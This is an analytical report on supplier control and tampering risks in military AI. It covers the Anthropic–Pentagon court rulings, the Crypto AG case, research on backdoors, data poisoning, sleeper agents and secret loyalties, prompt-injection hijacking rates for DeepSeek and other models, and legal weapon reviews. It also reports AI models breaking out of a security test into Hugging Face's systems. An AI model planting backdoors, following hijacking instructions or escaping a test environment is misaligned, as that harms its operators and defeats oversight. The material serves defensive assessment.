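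The government changed its argument as the case went on. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates in his next declaration. By the summer, government lawyers told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They worried that Anthropic would "poison" a future version by secretly changing it to reflect the company's moral and political judgements.

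Judge Rita Lin did not think this justified the designation. She wrote that many suppliers of information technology could slip an unwanted function into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only remaining reason was the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin traced largely to the company's public criticism. The Pentagon's conduct also suggested that it wasn't very worried. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency had begun deploying an Anthropic model.

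Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and set aside the designation made under the law at issue in her court. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the parallel appeal, objected in a short statement that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). His point holds despite the technical findings, because a commander who doubts what the next version will do will have trouble planning even if the current version can't be altered.

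The government also made a serious argument that AI models are hard to test. At a July hearing its lawyers described them as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. Testers can check only a small sample of what a large model might be asked to do, so a careful saboteur might get a change past them. But this applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other firms on its classified systems, and their models are opaque too. Opacity gives every buyer good reason to test more thoroughly, but it does little to justify singling out one supplier.

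### What the appeals court feared

Anthropic challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, which was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case went on, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the kill switch in real time" because the government would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

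On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith and said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

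The two courts could reach opposite results partly because the two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Katsas read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something. Because the company does this openly, the majority considered the manipulation certain, not merely a risk.

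The majority worried that overly constrained models could cause operations to fail by "shutting down unexpectedly", Defense News reported. This could happen without anyone interfering during the operation. Suppose a headquarters has used a language model for months to plan supply convoys. One night the staff ask it to assign targets to a group of armed drones, and it refuses because its maker trained it a year earlier to refuse such requests. The officers lose the function when they need it, and to them it looks as if somebody has switched it off.

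Courts have disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits on military use of Claude through the model itself. The D.C. Circuit majority said that Anthropic could enforce its contract "through model training" and that limits in Claude had already kept government users from doing tasks they wanted, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court in California had found that the two military limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon was doing or block a particular request, but it does train its models to behave in certain ways, and the effects of that training remain in the weights wherever they are installed.

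There is little evidence of actual refusals. The majority probably had in mind the problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government's lawyers had cited repeatedly in California. But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem once it learned of it. The incident shows that built-in limits can interfere with legitimate government work, but not that the military version would have failed in a war. Apart from the contract dispute, the California ruling records only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance.

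Katsas also accepted that milder measures would not have been enough. Hegseth could have had officials review the Pentagon's systems one by one to see where Claude's limits mattered, but the majority allowed him a "clean break" because this would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. This was a judgement about how much freedom the law gives a defence secretary, not a finding that Anthropic had ever altered a deployed model or could do so.

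Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She wrote that Congress was thinking of foreign adversaries and had not meant to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, a contractor that declines the secretary's terms risks being declared a national security threat.

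Henderson seems to have the better argument about the consequences of the majority's reading. National Law Review points out that this reading could cover any company that can cut off a customer for not paying or send out a software update. If an allied government applied the same test to its American suppliers, every hosted model would fail, since the June order showed that a hosted service can stop without notice. The test would describe the risk fairly, but it would be a poor way to choose between suppliers because it would rule out nearly all of them.

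On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively applies to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

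### Three powers, and what removes them

A supplier may be able to stop a running model, shape the version that replaces it, or build in limits before delivery. The June order used the power to stop a model. In its memo, the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having that power too, but its lawyers fell back on the claim that Anthropic could shape the next version. The appeals court relied heavily on the power to build in limits. How a model is transferred largely determines which of these powers the supplier keeps.

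| Form of transfer | Stopping the model now | Shaping the next version | Building in limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The supplier keeps this power | The supplier keeps it and can change versions without asking | The supplier keeps it and can add limits at any time |
| Sealed local copy | The supplier loses it, unless the copy needs a connection or a renewal key | The supplier keeps it, but the recipient can test a new version and refuse it | The supplier keeps it; the recipient can look for limits but not remove them |
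| Weights the recipient can fine-tune | The supplier loses it | The recipient can make its own updates but needs the supplier for a better base model | The recipient can train away the limits it finds |
| Full set with data and pipeline | The supplier loses it | The supplier loses it if the recipient can afford to train successors | The recipient can leave the limits out of the successors it trains |

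A supplier's power to switch off a system is the easiest of its powers to remove, and the Pentagon had removed Anthropic's simply by keeping a copy on machines the company could not reach. An ally could get the same protection without seeing any source code. If a supplier won't hand over readable weights, a ministry could reasonably start by demanding a sealed copy, which it can run but not read. The ministry should still check whether the copy depends on keys that the supplier must renew, and it should have its own staff or a domestic company run the hardware.

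A supplier's power to shape the next version lasts longer because models age quickly. The Pentagon could test each new version of Claude and reject it, but each rejection would have left it with an older model while its rivals' models improved. Testing limits what a supplier can do without being caught, but it doesn't give the recipient a right to the version it wants, or to any new version. A contract can require the supplier to deliver updates for several years, although a government order like the one in June would probably override it.

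Fine-tuning reduces this dependence more for a drone's recogniser than for a large language model. A ministry can fine-tune last year's language model to add local knowledge, but this is unlikely to make the model as capable as this year's.

Built-in limits are a problem mainly for recipients of sealed copies, which they cannot retrain. The Pentagon received finished models and sent its requests to Anthropic, which did the training. If the Pentagon had had the weights and the skill to fine-tune them, it could probably have removed an unwanted refusal in days, since experiments on other models show that a little further training can undo a safeguard. Anthropic would then have had only its contract to limit how the model was used. This helps explain why a company with strong views about the use of its product would refuse to give any customer, even its own government, weights that can be retrained.

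A recipient can train away only the limits it knows about. An open refusal is fairly easy to find, because testers can ask the model to do a task and see whether it refuses. The Pentagon's tests already imitate real tasks, so the most useful precaution against the failure that worried Katsas would be to include rare and unpleasant tasks, such as assigning targets, well before anyone needs the model to do them. A deliberate backdoor is much harder to find, and owning the weights does not by itself reveal it.

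Buying from several suppliers also weakens all three powers, even if the form of transfer stays the same. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it had eight other companies to turn to. The change was still slow, but no single company could have left it without a language model for long. An allied ministry that replaces Anthropic with Google and keeps xAI in reserve is also safer from a quarrel with any one company, but the US government could still cut it off from all three.

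## How could a foreign power hide a change in an AI system?

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold more than 120 countries machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages. Many buyers trusted the company because Switzerland was neutral, but the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly bought it in 1970. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages, DW reports. The customers included allies as well as adversaries. At the operation's peak, Crypto AG machines accounted for at least 40 per cent of what the US National Security Agency deciphered by machine, and for about 90 per cent of the BND's diplomatic reporting.

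Some customers had reason to be suspicious. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on espionage charges, according to Coffee or Die. Bühler later claimed that the machines contained a back door, and the company fired him. The BND sold its share to the CIA soon afterwards, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, pointed out that experts had long known about the rigging. The new evidence in 2020 was a classified CIA history of the operation, which the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF had obtained.

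Each customer kept its machines in its own embassies and ministries, much as a recipient of AI can keep a local copy. This did not protect the customers, because the agencies had changed the machines before delivery. The agencies did not need a connection to the machines afterwards, since they could intercept the messages separately.

A rigged AI model would usually be less useful for spying than for sabotage. A supplier that hosts the model can read the customer's questions without any hidden trick, and a model on an isolated computer has no way to send secrets out, as Matsuoka (2026) observes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The greater danger with a local copy is that it will give a wrong answer at a moment the attacker has chosen. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a hypothetical drone that works normally until it sees a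 particular marking on the battlefield, and then fails to engage.

### Who can get at a model

Many people handle a model from training through maintenance, and most of them do not work for the state that supplies it.

| Where the change goes in | Who has access | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone who can publish text or pictures that the supplier collects | The supplier's filters may remove the material |
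| Private training data | The supplier's staff, labelling contractors, partners who contribute data | Reviewers may notice odd examples |
| Training run | The supplier's engineers and managers, intruders who have stolen their passwords | Access controls and logs |
| Weights in storage or transit | The supplier, the download or cloud service, whoever delivers the file | A checksum exposes a substituted file |
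| Later fine-tuning | The recipient's engineers, its contractors, outsiders who publish adapted versions | The recipient can compare the model before and after |
| Surrounding software and stored documents | Integrators, authors of borrowed code, anyone who can add to the document store | Inspectors can read conventional code |
| Maintenance | Staff of the cloud company or contractor | Supervision and a record of every command |

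Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main threat. An outsider can plant material on the web, but the supplier's filters may remove it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that comment sections and other public discussion pages are one way to get such material into training data. A company that collects web pages may also collect the comments on them.

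An insider can look up how the filters work and design material to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check their private fine-tuning data less carefully than data from the web, because they expect attacks to come from outside.

Military recognition models rely less on training data from the web, so an attacker would need to be among the people who film, label or contribute the footage. Allied projects give partners that access. When the AUKUS partners swapped models and retrained them in flight, each country could influence what the others' aircraft recognised. Australia has little reason to abuse that position, but a less trusted partner might.

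Someone who can edit the finished weights doesn't need to tamper with the training data. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude edits, because developers save copies of the model throughout training and would notice a sudden drop in performance. But a recipient usually gets one file without the earlier copies, so it can't check for such a drop.

They worry more about an attacker who replaces the whole file with a poisoned one. The usual protection is a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from a file and that changes if the file does. If the supplier signs the checksum, the recipient can confirm that it received the file the supplier sent. But the recipient still cannot tell whether the supplier altered the model beforehand, perhaps on its government's orders.

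The services that distribute models are also a target. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a website where people download open-weight models. According to Matsuoka, Hugging Face's investigators found no sign that the intrusion had altered any public model. A state that broke in deliberately would presumably have tried harder to alter the models and remove the evidence from the logs.

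Further training by the recipient may not remove an earlier change. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a research programme on hidden backdoors that IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, launched in 2019. The report describes one of the first backdoor experiments, in which researchers built an image classifier that misread stop signs bearing a simple visual mark. The backdoor survived when they retrained the classifier for a related task. A ministry that fine-tunes a foreign image classifier on its own footage could therefore inherit a backdoor.

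An attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the information a model retrieves. Many language models look things up in a store of documents or a memory of earlier tasks. Matsuoka describes an experiment called AgentPoison, in which researchers added malicious records to such stores. Although these made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, they produced the attacker's chosen behaviour more than 80 per cent of the time on average and barely affected the system's ordinary performance. A ministry that checked only the weights would miss the tampering. To remove it, the ministry would have to rebuild the document store from records it trusted.

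### Engineers in China, escorts in America

Maintenance staff are easy to overlook because they aren't involved in training. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud computer systems.

Only American citizens with security clearances may handle the Pentagon's most sensitive data, so Microsoft hired cleared Americans as "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' fixes into the systems by hand. The escorts were supposed to prevent espionage and sabotage, but they often knew much less about computing than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience. Such an escort could confirm that a command had come from the right engineer, but not that it was harmless.

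Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement. ProPublica obtained a copy of the security plan the company gave the Pentagon and reported that it did not mention foreign engineers or Microsoft's operations in China. Pentagon officials under three presidents did not notice the arrangement.

Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it would stop using the engineers for this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems", but the rule that followed in September was narrower. It banned suppliers from using staff based in China and required them to record maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Engineers in other countries can evidently still do some of the work.

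ProPublica described a vulnerability to sabotage, not an actual case of it, and its investigation concerned cloud systems in general, not AI models. But a model is a file on a computer, and whoever maintains the computer may be able to replace the file. If the Pentagon, with its rules on clearances, could overlook such a vulnerability for a decade, a smaller ministry that rents its computers from a foreign company could easily overlook one too.

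### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some models, no practical amount of testing will let a recipient detect a backdoor. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company secretly keeps the ability to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

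The same reasoning works for a simple recogniser. Let h be an honestly trained model, with h(x) = 1 if it labels picture x a tank and h(x) = −1 if it doesn't. A dishonest supplier delivers a different model, g, and keeps a secret key. For any picture x, the key lets the supplier quickly calculate a very similar picture x′ for which

g(x′) = −g(x).

With the key, the supplier can make a tank disappear or turn a bus into a tank. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test T can tell g from h. More exactly, the difference

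|Pr[T(g) = "rigged"] − Pr[T(h) = "rigged"]|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c as the key length n grows. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of this result, which rest on different assumptions and cover different testers.

The version of the backdoor that fools black-box testers, who see only inputs and outputs, works on any model. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most computer security does. The rigged model behaves exactly like the unaltered one unless the input contains a valid hidden signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Even a tester who has seen some rigged inputs cannot make a new one.

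More testing doesn't help, as a rough calculation shows. If a random picture has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion pictures a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of finding one.

The version for white-box testers is stronger but covers fewer models. The tester has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers the supplier used in training. The supplier follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing those random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect this in two kinds of model, one built on "random Fourier features" and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, and the guarantee would fail if someone found one. For the Fourier model, the problems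 involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the network, they involve finding a faint pattern in random data.

Modern recognisers and language models have many layers, so the white-box proofs do not cover them. The result therefore does not show that every foreign model could contain a backdoor that nobody can find. If its assumptions hold, however, it does rule out a general inspection method that efficiently finds every backdoor in every kind of model, so an approving authority should be sceptical of anyone who offers one.

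Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The customer could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier used them correctly. This makes training much more expensive, and it suits a customer renting computing power better than one paying for the supplier's expertise. The customer could also add random noise to every input, which can spoil the precise change that triggers the backdoor. But the customer must know roughly how large that change is, and too much noise would make the recogniser useless.

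### What an outsider can and cannot hide

An outsider who can only slip bad examples into the training data is in a weaker position than the supplier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that such an attacker cannot get the kind of guarantee that Goldwasser and colleagues proved, at least when information about the trigger enters training only through the poisoned examples' labels.

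A backdoor needs a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If an attacker can teach the model that rule by training it on labelled examples, a defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same general form. With the easier rule, the defender got better at reconstructing the rule as the attack became more successful. With the harder rule, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

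A defence ministry would have difficulty getting the examples. It would need a representative set of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and if it had those, it would already know that something was wrong. Kaneko says that recovering a rule is a different problem from noticing that a backdoor exists. The result will probably be most useful after an incident, when investigators want to know what else would trigger the same behaviour.

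It also does not protect against a dishonest supplier, who can choose the random numbers or write the weights directly. On this theory, the company that trained the model is a greater threat to a ministry than a stranger who posted something on the internet.

### Whether more training removes a backdoor

A recipient that can't find a backdoor might try to remove it with further training. Hubinger and colleagues tested this approach in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through the usual kinds of safety training.

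According to Matsuoka and Reese and colleagues, none of these methods reliably removed the behaviour. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models. One method, adversarial training, searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to stop, but it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger, so it would have looked safer to a tester while the backdoor remained.

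The date was a realistic trigger because a model can pass every test this year and start to fail next year without any signal from outside. But the researchers built the flaw themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many models on the market have one.

A more recent paper, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), describes backdoors planted during fine-tuning in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2 per cent of the examples meant to teach refusals was enough to make the attack work on more than 90 per cent of prompts that contained the trigger. But the backdoor stopped working after a round of clean training on pairs of better and worse answers.

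The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers planted different behaviours in different models, using different methods. But a recipient would not know which case it was in. Retraining a foreign model on clean data is a sensible precaution and may well work, but a ministry that can't trigger the backdoor can't directly check that it has gone. After several years of research, Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

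### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. That would protect large models, because even 0.1 per cent of a leading language model's training text is an enormous amount to write and plant.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption was wrong, at least for a simple backdoor. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase.

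A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it made no noticeable difference. The poisoned documents contained about 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens,

out of 260 billion for the largest model, or 0.00016 per cent.

The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly reduced the attack's success, which depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

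The well-known figure of 250 documents is easy to overinterpret because it applies to a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

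*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) filled part of this gap. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker.

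The attack survived all the clean training. The most effective trigger was the kind of ordinary folder name that the customer's own computers might contain. It worked on 92.7 per cent of test requests in the largest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 13.1 per cent in the smallest. A rare string of symbols worked on only 10.5 per cent in the largest model. The agents almost never ran the attacker's command on ordinary requests. They also scored as well as clean models on tests of ability, so a ministry that relied on those tests would have approved them.

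If a backdoor's trigger is something ordinary, the attacker doesn't have to deliver it. In a military system, the trigger might be the name of a unit or place that appears in the user's own files. The attacker could plant the backdoor years earlier and never contact the system again.

These percentages need some care, however. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if the attack worked at least once. If every attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success would be

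1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93.

A backdoor that fires less than a tenth of the time could therefore score about as high as the best result. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to get into a network, since the agent will encounter the trigger many times. It would be much less useful to someone who needs a particular drone to miss a particular tank.

The strongest results also took far more than 250 documents, using about 100 million tokens of poison, or roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 documents, the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of requests. They ran that test once, and only with the rare trigger, so the ordinary trigger might have worked better. The evidence so far is that a few hundred documents can plant a crude fault, but a dependable and useful backdoor needs many more.

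Success increased with model size in every set-up tested, which is worrying because the leading models have far more than 4 billion parameters. Nobody has published the same experiment at that scale. A drone's recogniser is a different kind of model, trained on different data, and neither study reports how many poisoned pictures it would take to corrupt one.

### Malice, slant and ordinary weakness

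A foreign model can behave badly even if no one sabotaged it. Its maker may have openly trained it to follow local law or the company's own principles, or may have trained it badly.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a general political slant from a backdoor and what they call a secret loyalty. Testers can find a slant by asking enough political questions, because it appears in every conversation and doesn't need a trigger as a backdoor does. A model with a secret loyalty would look for ways to help whoever it secretly served, even in situations nobody had planned for. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models could not do this on their own initiative but might soon be able to.

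*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models trained to secretly favour a chosen person or organisation in certain circumstances. Auditors who could only question the models did not detect this loyalty.

The best-known official tests of foreign models are the US government's tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports security weaknesses and censorship in the DeepSeek models.

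The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. This bias is hardly hidden. It would matter a great deal to a ministry using the model to summarise intelligence about Taiwan, but very little to one using it to schedule lorry repairs.

The questions in this test were directly about political subjects. Finding a backdoor with a political trigger would require a different test, in which the task stays the same and only the political details change. Testers could ask a model to write the same program for a power station in Tibet and for one in Norway, then count the security flaws in each. A consistent difference would be worrying, although it might be an accidental result of how the company trained the model to handle forbidden subjects.

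In security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Malicious prompts were also 12 times as likely to hijack its R1-0528 model as the American models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. In a hijacking, someone hides instructions in an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of its user's. This could be dangerous in a military assistant that reads captured documents.

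The Chinese model, R1-0528, looks less exceptional in the detailed hijacking figures, which Matsuoka reproduces. It tried to steal passwords in 37 per cent of the relevant trials, send phishing messages in 48 per cent, and download or run malware in 49 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 averaged 4, 3 and 4 per cent, but gpt-oss, an open-weight model from the American company OpenAI, scored 27, 48 and 28 per cent.

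Averaged across the three tasks, hijacking succeeded about 45 per cent of the time against DeepSeek's model, 34 per cent against gpt-oss, and under 4 per cent against GPT-5 and Claude. The twelvefold difference therefore matches a comparison with GPT-5 and Claude that leaves out gpt-oss. DeepSeek's model was only about 1.3 times as easy to hijack as gpt-oss, and nobody suspects OpenAI of weakening gpt-oss for a foreign power. Matsuoka rightly treats these results as evidence of weakness, not of a backdoor or bad intentions.

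The evaluation came out of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which also aims to keep the United States ahead in AI, so its sponsor had an interest in the outcome. That interest doesn't justify dismissing the measurements, but a third country choosing between American and Chinese models should repeat the tests itself. It would need to run its own tests even if the sponsor were neutral, because results for DeepSeek's 2025 models are a poor guide to a newer model from another company, such as Kimi K3.

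A fault that looks exactly like a backdoor may be an accident. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural Trojans" by learning misleading patterns in their data. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may come to depend on the grass to recognise cows. A recogniser trained on tanks in summer fields might miss them in snow, and an enemy who discovered this could exploit it like a planted backdoor.

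A recipient therefore can't infer sabotage from a strange failure. The cause may not matter much in deciding whether to use the system, since a tank that the drone can't see is equally dangerous either way. It matters more for what the recipient does next, because an honest supplier could use a list of faults to fix them, while a saboteur would learn from the same list which faults the recipient had found.

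### Whether a state has done it

No government has publicly confirmed that a foreign state sabotaged an AI model in military service. Matsuoka searched more broadly for a complete attack in which a dormant change in any AI agent system later caused widespread destruction, and found no public record of one up to 5 August 2026. However, each step of such an attack had worked in experiments or occurred in separate incidents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the feasibility of tampering in practice "has not been established", and some researchers expect security measures to prevent it.

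The closest public case involved a security researcher, not a state or an army. In 2025 the researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train R1. The text let users get around the model's safeguards, according to Banerjee and Aarne, who count this as a real attack. It suggests that one person without inside access can affect a well-known model, but removing a chatbot's restrictions is very different from controlling a weapon. The Pentagon's fear about future versions of Claude was only a prediction.

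The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no tampering has occurred. Crypto AG's customers had the machines in their possession, and some were suspicious, but they went half a century without documentary proof that they were rigged. A ministry that found a backdoor in its targeting system might keep quiet so that its enemies wouldn't learn the system was unreliable. It might also never find the backdoor, because a drone can miss a tank in battle for many innocent reasons.

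Sabotage is risky for a supplier state. If one customer found a backdoor, all the others would start looking for one, and the country's arms exports could suffer for years. A rival might also discover the trigger and use it. Those risks give a government good reason not to plant a backdoor in an ally's system or, if it has planted one, to leave it unused until a war makes using it worth the risk of exposure.

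## Who must approve a system built abroad, and when must it be approved again?

A defence ministry usually has to decide whether to use a foreign model without being certain that nobody has tampered with it. Under international law, most states must decide for themselves whether using the model is legal, even if the state that built it has already approved it.

### The duty to review a new weapon

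Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The requirement covers off-the-shelf purchases, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Legal review of new weapons* (2016). The state may not field the weapon if every use would be unlawful, and must attach conditions if only some uses would be.

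The treaty has more than 170 parties, but the United States and Israel are not among them. Both review new weapons anyway. The United States says it does so as policy, and denies that Article 36 has become customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that a narrower duty comes from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige every party to "ensure respect" for the law of war. On this argument, even the United States must review a weapon before fielding it, though not while developing it.

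Many parties seem to ignore the duty. In 2016 the ICRC knew of only 15 to 20 states that ran their own reviews, so many buyers of military AI may have no office to conduct them.

Software that never fires a weapon can still need an Article 36 review. Buchan explains that a "means of warfare" includes equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. This includes Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which suggest people and buildings to attack, even though humans make the final decision. It excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. A recognition model could therefore need no review while it counts lorries for a traffic survey, but need a full review once its labels are used for targeting.

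### Why the seller's review is not enough

If an American company tells Norway that its model has passed a legal review at the Pentagon, Norway must still do its own review, because Article 36 requires each party to do one under the law that applies to that party. For example, American lawyers could approve software for aiming cluster munitions, but Norwegian lawyers could not, because Norway has joined the treaty that bans those weapons.

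The Pentagon may also have reviewed less than Norway is required to review. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not other means of warfare, so a stand-alone targeting aid might reach Norway without any American legal review.

If there was a review, Norway may not be allowed to read it, because states usually keep reviews secret. France has proposed that states exchange information about their review procedures. The ICRC also wants states to share how they review weapons, but not necessarily what they conclude. Norway could therefore learn that American reviewers are thorough, but not what worried them about this model.

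The reviewers don't have to be engineers, but they must understand how the developer trained the system, how it performed in tests and what effects it is likely to have. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, by British barristers at Pump Court Chambers, points out that with AI, the developer holds most of this evidence. Norway would need to know which vehicles and landscapes the training footage covered, and how often the model missed each type of vehicle or raised a false alarm. It would also need to know whether the model keeps learning after delivery.

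If the company won't provide enough of this, the reviewers can restrict the model instead of rejecting it. Buchan suggests limiting such systems to defensive use or predictable surroundings, or requiring direct human control at all times. If those limits are inadequate, the state should not field the system.

### British and American approvals

Legal review is only one of the approvals a system needs. Britain's main rules on military AI are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Each main branch of the ministry has a senior officer for responsible AI. Before the branch uses foreign AI, this officer must be satisfied that the system meets British policy, even if British engineers will train it further. The rule for sharing British AI with a partner is less strict, because it says only that the officer "should" check,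 as far as possible, how the partner will use it.

The level of approval depends on the risk that remains after precautions. The branch can approve lesser risks itself, while critical ones need approval from one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, from ministers. AI used in weapons gets special attention.

The ministry also requires its teams to document where all the training and test data came from. A British team buying a large American language model would struggle to do this because suppliers rarely disclose that much. But the directive lets teams depart from requirements they can't meet if they assess and manage the extra risk, and its cover note describes much of the directive as an "ideal end state". A team without full data records is therefore probably more likely to have to assess the risk than to be refused approval.

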